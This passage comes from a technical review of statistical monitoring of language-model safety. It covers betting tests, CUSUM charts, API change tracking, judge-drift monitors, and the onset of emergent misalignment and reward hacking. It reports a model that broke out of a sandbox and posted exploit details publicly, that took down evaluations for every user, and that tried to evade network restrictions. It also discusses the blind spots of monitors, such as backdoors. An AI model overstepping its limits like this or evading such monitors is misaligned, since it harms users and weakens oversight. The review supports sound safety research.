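5. If the wealth has reached 20, report a change. Otherwise retrain the network on all the scores so far and continue.

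If the two models produce the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. The network must never be trained on the current scores before the bet on them is made, so retraining comes last.

Suppose the network has learned to return 0.2 for a score of 0.05 and −0.2 for a score of 0.6. If the original model scores 0.05 on a prompt and the current model scores 0.6, that prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and nine such prompts in a row are enough to raise an alarm. If the scores are reversed, the prompt multiplies the wealth by 0.6.

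The network detects any difference in the scores, including a fatter tail that leaves the mean unchanged. An alarm therefore means only that the distribution has changed, and a model that had become less toxic would also trigger one. Because the same scorer rates both answers, a scorer that suddenly becomes stricter affects both sides of the bet and causes no alarm by itself.

For auditors who want to ignore small changes, the test has a tolerance ε, and step 4 divides the multiplier by exp(ε). The tolerance applies to the distance between the two score distributions, defined as the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network φ could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so the 5% limit on false alarms still holds. But the division is repeated for every prompt. With ε = 0.0038, a value from the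 experiments, it shrinks the wealth by a factor of about 2,000 over 2,000 prompts, and the bets have to make up that loss before an alarm is possible.

In their main experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned each of three open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 1.1 and Mistral) on 50,000 unsafe answers, which gave ten altered checkpoints per model. They scored toxicity with Perspective API, an automated rater, set ε to zero, and ran the test 48 times on each checkpoint, with up to 2,000 prompts per run. The test detected a change in almost 80% of runs even for the checkpoints closest to the original. For more distant checkpoints it needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred.

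Those numbers look better than the 1,140 answers per version needed to detect a rise in the unsafe-answer rate from 2% to 4%, but the task was different because fine-tuning on 50,000 unsafe answers is a large intervention and a graded score carries more information than a yes-or-no verdict. Most of the altered Llama checkpoints were 0.03 to 0.045 away from the original in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. For comparison, the original's mean toxicity was about 0.07.

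To count false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, in 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. So few runs are a weak check, because a test with a true rate of 10% would still produce at most one false alarm in 24 runs about 29% of the time. The proof is stronger evidence for the 5% limit.

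They also compared the betting test with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test for whether two samples come from the same distribution, which they repeated after every batch of 25 prompts. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave false alarms in two of 24 runs for Llama, two of 24 for Gemma and none for Mistral. The betting test gave a false alarm in one run for Llama and in none for Gemma or Mistral. Theory predicts more false alarms from the repeated Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, as happened here, but the counts are too small to be strong evidence.

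When the researchers added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates. A scorer whose errors differ between the two models could distort the result, because the network would learn that difference and bet on it.

In a second experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation, text classification and turning code into text. They weren't trying to make the model toxic, but mean toxicity rose in all five versions. One version, trained on code descriptions, stereotype detection and sentence rewriting, became more toxic than a publicly available Llama 3 deliberately tuned to refuse less. To choose the tolerance ε, the researchers measured the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings (a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7, for example),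 which was 0.0038. With ε set to that value, the test flagged all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. As they raised ε towards a version's estimated distance from Llama 3, the test flagged that version less often, as expected.

Setting ε this way is sensible, but the estimate may be too low, because the estimated distance kept growing as the network trained on more samples and had not levelled off when the dataset ran out. If it is too low, a harmless change that the auditor meant to allow can fall outside the tolerance, and the 5% limit no longer applies to it. Richter and colleagues also say that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. General prompts would rarely contain the trigger, so the scores would barely change.

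The test compares two given models and doesn't search a series for an unknown date. An auditor who repeats it every month starts a new bet each time. The 5% limit applies to each bet separately unless the auditor divides the stake among the bets.

### Any change, or a change in safety

A much cheaper approach is to test whether the model has changed at all. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* introduced a benchmark for this, TinyChange, which makes 58 variants of a model, with changes ranging from very slight to severe. It makes them by full fine-tuning on 1 to 512 ordinary conversations, by fine-tuning on the same conversations with LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights), by deleting between a thousandth and all of the weights, and by adding random noise to every weight. The researchers applied TinyChange to five open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants,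 and compared three ways of telling a variant from its original.

Log-probability tracking sends the model the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the model's probabilities for the most likely candidates. These probabilities vary slightly between requests because other users' requests share the same hardware, so the method averages ten readings per model and measures how far the averages differ. Output comparison collects 50-token answers to 25 prompts from each model and compares the two sets. The third method compares accuracy, question by question, on 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark.

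| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Smallest share of deleted weights it detects well | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | 6% | $332 |
| Output comparison | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | 50% | $146 |

Here, AUC is the probability that a test on a changed model gives a higher reading than a test on an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Detects well" means an AUC of at least 0.9, and the costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The intervals for the first two methods overlap a lot, partly because only five models were tested, so the only clear advantage of log probabilities is their lower price. All three methods drew ten samples per prompt. Output comparison would detect changes better with more samples, but it would also cost more.

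An AUC of 0.915 does not mean that a monitor can run unattended. It averages over all thresholds, including ones that would give far too many false alarms. A service tested every hour undergoes 8,760 tests a year, so even a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. (When the researchers monitored real services, they used a much stricter rule.)

LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect. With the settings in TinyChange, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights of the smallest Qwen model about as far as one step of full fine-tuning did. Many services also don't return the log probabilities that some detection methods need. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* avoids needing them by using prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model is enough to change which one it outputs. On TinyChange, this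 approach performed about as well as log-probability methods, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that also read only the output.

These experiments do not measure safety. TinyChange grades its variants by the size of the edit and reports no unsafe-answer rates. One step of fine-tuning on a harmless conversation can trigger the log-probability test, even though the unsafe-answer rate may stay the same to three decimal places.

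The test can also miss changes that reduce safety. If a provider switches off a safety filter outside the model, the service becomes less safe, but the model's response to "x" stays the same. The test could also miss a backdoor that doesn't affect the first token of responses to ordinary prompts.

The evidence suggests that large edits do not reliably damage safety more than small ones. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even when the data contain nothing harmful. They also found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up caused surprising variation in the measured safety of the resulting model. The Llama versions that became more toxic after training on ordinary tasks fit this pattern. An alarm about an unspecified change is therefore worth investigating,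 but the size of the change gives little indication of what the investigation will find.

The two kinds of test work best in sequence. A provider or auditor can run the cheap test every hour and pay for a thousand or more safety answers only after it signals a change. The cheap test misses changes outside the model, so a scheduled safety test, perhaps monthly, is still necessary.

### A changed product or a changed judge

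Teams that run a product on a language model often have a judge score its answers continuously, and a fall in the scores may come from a change in either the model or the judge. Li built a monitor to tell these two causes apart and tested it on changes to the judge whose dates were known. The scores measured quality, such as helpfulness and accuracy, rather than safety.

The monitor needs a set of old human-scored answers, which Li calls anchors. At regular intervals, the current judge scores one anchor again, and a betting test tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human one. The anchors and their human scores never change, so if the average gap moves, the judge has changed. A second betting test checks whether the scores of new answers fall.

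When only the anchor test signals, the verdict is "judge". When the product test signals first, the monitor waits for a set number of further items, called the guard window, in case the anchor test signals late. If the anchor test signals within that window, the verdict is still "judge", because scores from a changed judge aren't reliable evidence about the product. Otherwise, the verdict is "product".

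Li used about 1,500 assistant answers, scored on five qualities, and about 1,500 summaries, scored on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items with a change at item 300, and each condition had 60 streams. The main configuration had 200 anchors, and the judge re-scored one after every fifth item, which gave 240 anchor readings per stream. For the assistant answers, the test used ten bets, one in each direction for each quality, and raised an alarm when any of them reached 100, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%.

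Two of the judge changes were realistic. In one, a different Gemini model replaced the original judge and scored slightly more leniently, raising most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. In the other, the same judge received a stricter prompt, which lowered most averages by 0.04 to 0.23. Li also compared the betting test with two older detectors on the same anchor readings. One was a z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window, repeated after every reading. The other was a Page-Hinkley detector with its threshold set on 60 extra unchanged streams.

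| Detector | Material | False alarms on unchanged streams | Lenient judge: detected, median delay in items | Strict prompt: detected, median delay in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated z-test | Answers | 75% | 73%, 130 | 73%, 138 |
| | Summaries | 67% | 83%, 168 | 83%, 72 |
| Page-Hinkley | Answers | 8% | 8%, 555 | 65%, 530 |
| | Summaries | 3% | 40%, 550 | 100%, 248 |
| Betting test | Answers | 3% | 97%, 498 | 97%, 370 |
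| | Summaries | 3% | 83%, 555 | 100%, 205 |

The z-test is quick because it signals at almost any fluctuation. Li describes it as the usual practice in industry, but a team relying on it would spend most of its time investigating judges that hadn't changed. The Page-Hinkley detector raised few false alarms but missed the lenient judge in 92% of the streams of assistant answers. A different allowance might have suited such a small shift better, so this result doesn't show that CUSUM-type charts in general would miss it. The betting test needed no extra streams for calibration, and its stake adapts to the size of the shift as readings come in.

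However, its median delay was 498 items, or about 100 anchor readings, which a product with little traffic could take weeks to produce.

Some of the paper's detection figures seem to disagree. For the lenient judge on assistant answers, the betting test's detection rate is 97% in the comparison of detectors but 60 out of 60 elsewhere. The comparison probably leaves out alarms raised before the change. The z-test's figures fit this explanation. On the same streams, 16 of its 60 alarms came early, and the remaining 44 out of 60 give the 73% in the table. On summaries, ten came early and the other 50 give its 83%. Two early alarms would explain the betting test's 97%, which is 58 out of 60.

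Correct attribution is a separate count again, because the monitor can detect a judge change and still blame the product. This happened with the strict prompt, which pushed down the scores of new answers as well as those of the anchors. Li ran 120 such streams of assistant answers, half of them with a real product regression at the same time. With a guard window of 50 items, the monitor blamed the product in 29 of them, and with a window of 300 in 10. On summaries, where the strict prompt lowered scores further and the anchors reacted sooner, the errors fell from 5 in 120 to none. (Li's abstract gives this last result as 240 correct out of 240, but the detailed results cover 120 streams.)

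The lenient judge could hardly have caused this mistake. The product test looks only for falling scores, and a lenient judge raises them.

The method is unreliable with too few anchors. With 50 anchors, one reading every 20 items and a large artificial drop in the judge's scores, the monitor wrongly reported a product change in 48 of 60 streams of assistant answers and 58 of 60 streams of summaries, because the product test reached its threshold first. A team that makes its product test more sensitive therefore has to re-score anchors more often or use a longer guard window.

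Real product regressions were harder to catch than judge changes. Li confined each regression to a single topic and a single quality, such as the helpfulness of creative writing. The main configuration detected 41 of 60 on assistant answers and 56 of 60 on summaries. A version that pooled all topics never detected the milder regression on assistant answers at any of the three budgets. An overall unsafe-answer rate can similarly hide a rise in unsafe answers to one category of request.

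The main configuration cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every item. This total included about 12.5% for a cheap judge to score every item, 30% for the expensive judge to score 30% of the items, and 20% for the anchors. A cheaper configuration cost 21% as much as the full expensive scoring but missed 95% of the product regressions. Neither total includes the cost of the human scores.

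These results come from two real judge changes and one artificial one, on two sets of material. The 60 streams in each condition reuse the same items and stored scores, so 60 out of 60 means that the monitor reliably catches that one change, not that it would catch 60 different changes.

The design should carry over to safety judges. If a judge's rate of wrong flags rose from 0.2% to 1.6%, it would flag about eight of 500 anchors that people had labelled safe, instead of one. But frozen anchors can't reveal when an unchanged judge makes more mistakes on a new model's style of writing. The anchors are old answers, so the judge's results on them would stay the same, and its extra mistakes on the new answers would look like a change in the product. To rule that out, people need to label some of the new version's answers too.

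### CUSUM on a mammography classifier

Prathapan and colleagues tested an ordinary CUSUM chart on a cancer-detection model using real mammograms. They gave the model 100 cancer-free exams a day and charted its specificity, the share of those exams that it correctly cleared. This is a daily proportion, as a daily rate of unsafe answers would be. After 60 days they began passing the images through a noise-reducing filter, as a clinic might do after a software update. Specificity rose from 0.837 to 0.876, an increase of about 1.6 standard deviations of the daily figure.

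They repeated this 1,000 times with different random selections of exams. In the table, k and h are again the chart's allowance and threshold, in standard deviations.

| k | h | Average delay (days) | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 990 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 | 14,979 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 | no false alarms |

A delay of three to nine days, or 300 to 900 exams, is short, and all four delays were slightly below the theoretical values. The false-alarm figures are much less certain. Each run had only 60 days before the change, so 1,000 runs provide at most 60,000 days. The figure of 14,979 comes from only four false alarms. The chart also starts from zero in every run and can hardly signal in the first few days, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be over a year.

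Raising the threshold h does not always make false alarms much rarer. On the simulated AUC scores, with k = 0.6, raising h from 4 to 5 lengthened the average delay from 26 to 39 days but left the time between false alarms almost unchanged, at 468 and 474 days. On normally distributed data, the same increase tripled the time between false alarms, from 404 to 1,251 days.

Prathapan and colleagues knew the correct baseline in the mammogram experiment, but a clinic would first have to estimate it during a start-up period. They charted specificity because the screening data contained too few cancers to track the share the model detects. Safety teams have a similar difficulty when the failures that matter most are the rarest.

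### Fixed and moving baselines

All the detectors so far compare new data with a fixed baseline. This is safe for anchors, which never change, and for a fixed set of test prompts. With live traffic, a fixed baseline produces alarms when the traffic changes, even if the model has not.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured how often a monitor for safety classifiers detects a shift. A safety classifier reads users' prompts and estimates the probability that each is harmful. Leong's monitor uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare the last 100 or 200 estimates with a fixed reference sample, and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. The experiment covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift, each starting at a known point, in 800 runs. Every run had a twin stream without a shift, and an alarm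 counted as a hit only if the monitor raised no alarm on the twin.

By that standard, the monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts. Without the condition on the twin, it would have been 91.5%, which suggests that a few of the apparent detections were due to chance. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts. But the shifts were drastic, mostly from harmless prompts to harmful ones, and a classifier that works well should give very different scores after such a shift. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a monitor detects a change in traffic, not whether it detects that a classifier has become less accurate.

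The false-alarm rate on unchanged streams ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic.

The obvious remedy is a moving baseline, which compares each new value with the most recent ones. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested fixed and moving baselines in a simulation of five AI agents that answered questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to a fifth of the questions changed over time, so properly working agents had to change their behaviour too. A control chart with limits fixed during an early period soon signalled repeatedly, although the agents were only adapting to the new answers. A chart that took its limits from the previous 200 steps rarely signalled. But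 a moving baseline can also hide a harmful change if it is slow enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

A moving baseline can hide a slow rise. Suppose a team tests 500 prompts a week and the unsafe-answer rate rises from 2% by 0.05 percentage points a week, doubling in 40 weeks. If the baseline is the average of the previous ten weeks, the true rate in any week is only about 0.28 points above it. That is less than half the standard error of one week's result, so a chart with limits at three standard errors would probably miss the rise, even after the rate has doubled. Without chance variation, the CUSUM tuned to a rise from 2% to 4%, with its baseline fixed at 2%, would signal by about week 28, when the rate is near 3.4%. Chance variation would usually make it signal earlier.

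A safety metric measured on a fixed set of prompts should have a fixed baseline, because a change in the prompts can't explain a decline in safety. For metrics from live traffic, a team can run two charts. One uses a moving baseline to detect sudden breaks without reacting to every gradual change in what users ask. The other uses the baseline from the last full safety evaluation, which the team resets only after a new evaluation, even if the alarms become a nuisance.

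## Shifts between checkpoints of one training run

A series of checkpoints has no flat baseline, but a developer that saved them can test any of them later with more prompts or with a judge that didn't exist during the run.

This makes it cheap to date a single lasting jump. Suppose a run has 400 checkpoints, and the unsafe-answer rate is 2% at the first and 4% at the last. The developer tests the middle checkpoint, keeps the half of the run that contains the jump, and repeats. Nine tests find the exact place. With 2,000 answers per test and a cut-off of 58 unsafe answers, the chance of a wrong turn anywhere is under 5%. The search takes 18,000 answers, whereas testing every checkpoint would take 800,000. It fails if the rate climbs gradually, or rises and then falls back. (These are worked figures, as are those for the remedies below, and they assume independent answers.)

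Testing every checkpoint gives a full curve, but a chart designed for a flat baseline signals repeatedly on a rising one. If the unsafe rate climbs steadily from 2% to 6% over 40 checkpoints, with 500 prompts each and no chance variation, a CUSUM tuned to a rise from 2% to 4% first signals at the 16th checkpoint. If the developer restarts it after each alarm, it signals 15 times in all, including at every checkpoint from the 34th onward, even though the trend never changes.

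Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, compared the attention weights of successive checkpoints and found cosine similarities between 0.94 and 1, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction. A metric that changes this slowly can stay above or below its average for a long time, and a method that assumes independent points will report these stretches as shifts. If the correlation between values is 0.9 for neighbouring checkpoints and shrinks geometrically with distance, an average over 40 checkpoints is only about as precise as an average over three independent ones.

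### Removing the trend

The simplest remedy is to chart the difference between each checkpoint and the one before it. A steady trend then becomes a constant, and a jump becomes a single spike. But each difference contains two sampling errors. At a rate of 4%, with 500 fresh prompts per checkpoint, the standard error is 0.88 points for one rate and 1.24 points for a difference. Limits at three standard errors are 3.7 points either side of the trend. A two-point jump affects only one difference, which crosses the limits about 8% of the time. A CUSUM on the differences doesn't recover the lost evidence, because adding up successive differences cancels every measurement except the first and the last.

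A developer can instead fit a curve to the early checkpoints and track how far later ones depart from it. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a detector of this kind for reinforcement learning. The detector estimates the expected value of a correlation from the early phase of training, using a regression that gives outliers less weight, and raises an alarm when the current value is more than 0.5 below it. This cut-off is fixed, and the paper doesn't state a limit on false alarms.

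Extrapolation quickly becomes unreliable. If a straight line is fitted to the first 20 checkpoints, its standard error is 0.8 times that of a single measurement by the 30th checkpoint and 1.2 times by the 40th. Checkpoint number may also be the wrong horizontal axis. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment usually rises logarithmically as the loss on the training data falls. If this holds within a run, a sudden drop in loss will produce a sudden rise in misalignment, but a chart of misalignment against loss would show nothing unusual. The paper's main example plots final loss, however, so it is weaker evidence about intermediate checkpoints.

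A reference run removes the trend without assuming anything about its shape. The developer trains a second copy on harmless data, with the same settings, and charts the gap between the two runs at each step. The gap is as noisy as the difference between neighbouring checkpoints (1.24 points), but a two-point jump persists in the gap, so a CUSUM can accumulate the evidence. A CUSUM tuned for that jump, with a false alarm about once in 400 checkpoints, signals after about four checkpoints on average. This method requires a second training run, and the two runs may differ for reasons other than the data, such as the random seed.

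### CUSUM and ruptures on a grammar benchmark

In a study of language learning rather than safety, Manna and colleagues applied CUSUM and offline segmentation (with the Python library ruptures) to a series of checkpoints. They trained a small language model on 100 million words and tested it on the 67 categories of BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence breaks a grammatical rule. For each category, they charted the gap in log perplexity between the correct and incorrect sentences. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model, so a model that has learned the rule should give the correct sentences lower values. The checkpoints ran from step 100 to step 30,800, with more of them early on.

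Their version of CUSUM differs from Page's chart. For every possible split t, it takes

Cₜ = | mean gap after t − mean gap up to t |,

and the split with the largest Cₜ becomes the change point. There is no threshold, so every series gets a change point, even one that is pure noise. A trend causes a further problem. On a straight line that rises by b per checkpoint, Cₜ equals bT/2 at every split, where T is the number of checkpoints, so chance alone determines the date. Chance also favours the ends of the series. With 40 independent measurements, Cₜ is 2.3 times as noisy for a split after the second checkpoint as for one in the middle. Manna and colleagues exclude a few checkpoints at each end, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

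They used ruptures to look for any change in the distribution of the gap, not just in its mean, and took the first change point it found. The table gives each method's average date for the three patterns in the data.

| Model's preference | Categories | CUSUM, average step | Ruptures, average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, correct late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
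| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The averages are fairly close in the first and last rows, largely because averaging hides differences between individual dates. In the first row, 18 of the 34 CUSUM dates are at step 1,250 or earlier and nine are at step 20,000 or later. Ruptures returned only five different dates for all 67 categories, between steps 3,450 and 9,750, perhaps because it searched a coarse grid. By a count from the published dates, the two methods came within 1,000 steps of each other in only two categories and were more than 10,000 steps apart in 20.

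Manna and colleagues preferred CUSUM because it separated the three patterns more clearly. But they defined the patterns by the sign of the gap in the first and last 30% of checkpoints, so a category in which the sign flips is likely to get a later date anyway. A safety team using the same statistic could simulate series with the observed trend but no jump, and accept a date only if its Cₜ is larger than nearly all the simulated values.

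### When emergent misalignment begins

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers have examined closely how abruptly it begins, but in the studies covered here they date the onset with significance tests or fixed thresholds instead of formal change-point methods.

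Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and, as a reference, a second copy of each on secure code. About every five steps, they collected three completions for each of 240 neutral sentence openings, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a checkpoint as safe if the copy trained on insecure code did not score significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

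Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe checkpoint was step 8 with both seeds, and its final scores were 3.1 and 4.4 points below those of its reference copies. With the first seed, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. Qwen3-235B ended only 1.0 and 1.2 points below its references. Its last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so changing only the seed moved it by more than a quarter of the run.

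A "safe" checkpoint may also have shifted by too little for the test to detect. With 720 completions per copy, an unpaired test has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.15 to 0.26 standard deviations, depending on how similar the completions to one prompt are. It is less likely to detect smaller shifts, so the true onset could be earlier than the reported one.

The date of a shift also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that changes in style and persona peaked first, while alignment degraded last and accounted for only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour. A detector that responds to any change in a model's output would therefore signal well before the model's safety declined.

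Internal measurements take less work than collecting and judging answers, and they would be especially useful if they changed before behaviour did. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with a checkpoint every ten steps. At each checkpoint, they recorded the model's average internal activations on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far these had moved along seven directions linked to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. A regression fitted on other training runs converted the seven numbers into a predicted share of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm when the prediction passed 6%.

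The monitor missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints at which the measured share of misaligned answers was above 6%, and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251. Among 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the share crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The monitor can therefore substitute for behavioural tests and needs fewer resources, but it does not give early warning. The result is weak evidence on whether internal changes precede behavioural ones, because the regression was trained to predict the share of misaligned answers at the same checkpoint.

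Nghiem and colleagues also show why internal measurements need a reference run. They fine-tuned each of four models on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. For Llama, harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training did. Yet across all four models, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.5% after harmless training and reached 7 to 26% after dangerous training. A chart of activation movement could easily have raised an alarm in both cases.

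Other studies disagree about whether internal changes give a warning. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) measured the geometric shape of internal representations during fine-tuning. The shape changed fastest at the same time as the model's next-token probabilities did or, in several cases, slightly earlier. However, in three of the four models, the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed near its noise floor of 2 to 3% throughout. That left it almost no room to fall, so it could hardly show a loss of safety.

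Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found no dependable internal signal of misalignment. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, saving a checkpoint every five steps, to try to reproduce a sharp transition inside the model that Turner and colleagues (2025) had reported. They measured how sharply the direction of the weight updates turned. The direction turned abruptly around step 200, but this turn did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases of training, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

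They also found that an abrupt change in behaviour can have a superficial cause. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model seemed to recover within 40 examples of safe advice, and further risky advice then failed to misalign it again. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the sudden recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

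### Reward hacking with a planted bias

Reward hacking means raising the training score without doing the task better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) made it measurable by deliberately biasing the reward. One judge scored each answer without the bias (the clean score), and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. Subtracting the clean score from the total removes any trend in answer quality, much as a reference run would. Developers have no such clean score in ordinary training.

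Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which both the smoothed gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature reached their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common date. Six of the eight runs showed hacking, with onsets between steps 68 and 478. In four of them, all 12 pairs gave dates within 14 steps of each other. In the run that rewarded a strict output format, the dates ranged from step 301 to step 443. The model adopted that format too gradually for the onset to have a single date, with the share of answers using it taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

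They also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the onset without access to the clean scores. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and narrows down the range of steps. The best version missed the reference date by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the slow format run. Monitors that examined one step at a time found no onset in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison shows how accurately the detectors date a change but can't show how often they raise false alarms.

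### A risk that training audits missed

A detector cannot flag a shift that does not affect its metric. Rao and colleagues found that StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, gave no strong signal on their misaligned models. Emergent misalignment mostly produces harmful answers to harmless questions, which the benchmark doesn't include.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more serious case. Anthropic ran regular automated behavioural audits during training, and it observed a few dozen significant incidents once early versions were in use inside the company. In one, a tester asked the model to break out of a sandbox (an isolated test computer) and report back, and the model also posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. In another, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and the model took down all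 similar evaluations for every user.

The audits had not shown Anthropic clearly how severe such behaviour could be, because they did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well. In a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, the model had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real use. A 24-hour check before internal release also missed the worst behaviour, and Anthropic later concluded that it had not tested long sessions hard enough.

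All the versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated the model's propensities, so even a more sensitive chart of those scores would have shown an improvement. The added risk came mainly from greater capability and the new uses it allowed, which made rare failures more harmful. A failure rate doesn't capture that added harm because it counts minor and disastrous failures equally.

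Anthropic has since added targeted tests and is investing in more evaluations that run inside the software its agents use. Long sessions in that software need their own metric because a large change in their failure rate can barely move the overall rate. Suppose long sessions make up 2% of an audit, their failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the overall failure rate is about 2%. The overall rate then rises by only 0.018 percentage points, and detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 9.5 million test cases per checkpoint. If the developer tests long sessions separately, about 1,060 sessions per checkpoint are enough, although each costs far more to run than a single answer.

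## What monitoring of deployed models has caught and missed

Users and auditors can monitor a deployed model only by sending it prompts. Its developer also has user feedback, server logs and a list of its releases. Outside trackers have flagged dozens of apparent changes, but providers have explained few of them. Developers have also published accounts of regressions that their own tests missed. Most of these cases concern answer quality or changes of an unknown kind, and none includes a chart of an unsafe-answer rate.

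### Hourly tracking of 189 services

The tracker in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* ran the one-token log-probability test on 189 endpoints from ten providers. Its alarm rule has four steps, repeated every hour:

1. Average each token's log probability over the latest 24 readings, and again over the 24 readings before those.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
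3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of this statistic over a running window of 100 readings.
4. Report a change if the statistic is at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean and also above 1.0.

The relative condition protects against false alarms on endpoints that always fluctuate a lot. The absolute condition filters out small shifts, since a value of 1.0 means the token probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The live tracker was therefore less sensitive than the version the researchers tested on TinyChange, which had no absolute condition.

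This is a threshold rule without a proven limit on false alarms. If nothing is known about the shape of the distribution, a threshold of twelve standard deviations guarantees only that a reading crosses it by chance less than 0.7% of the time. Over about 375,000 hourly readings, that bound would allow some 2,600 false alarms. The real number is probably tiny, but the researchers couldn't count it because they had no record of true changes.

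Anyone copying the rule should take the running mean and standard deviation from readings at least a day old. After a sudden change, the statistic climbs for 24 hours as new readings fill the later window. If the running window includes that climb, the standard deviation grows too, and the peak may be only about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean.

The tracker flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Many endpoints were available for only part of the study, so the table gives the total tracking time for each provider.

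| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years of tracking | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
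| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

These counts are too small for a reliable ranking. Several rates depend on one or two alarms, and OpenAI's count of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint-year. Two of the 37 changes also appeared on the paid endpoint for the same model, so there were probably no more than 35 separate events.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly downloadable weights. Such a model can change even if its weights don't, because the provider chooses the numerical precision, the serving software and the hardware.

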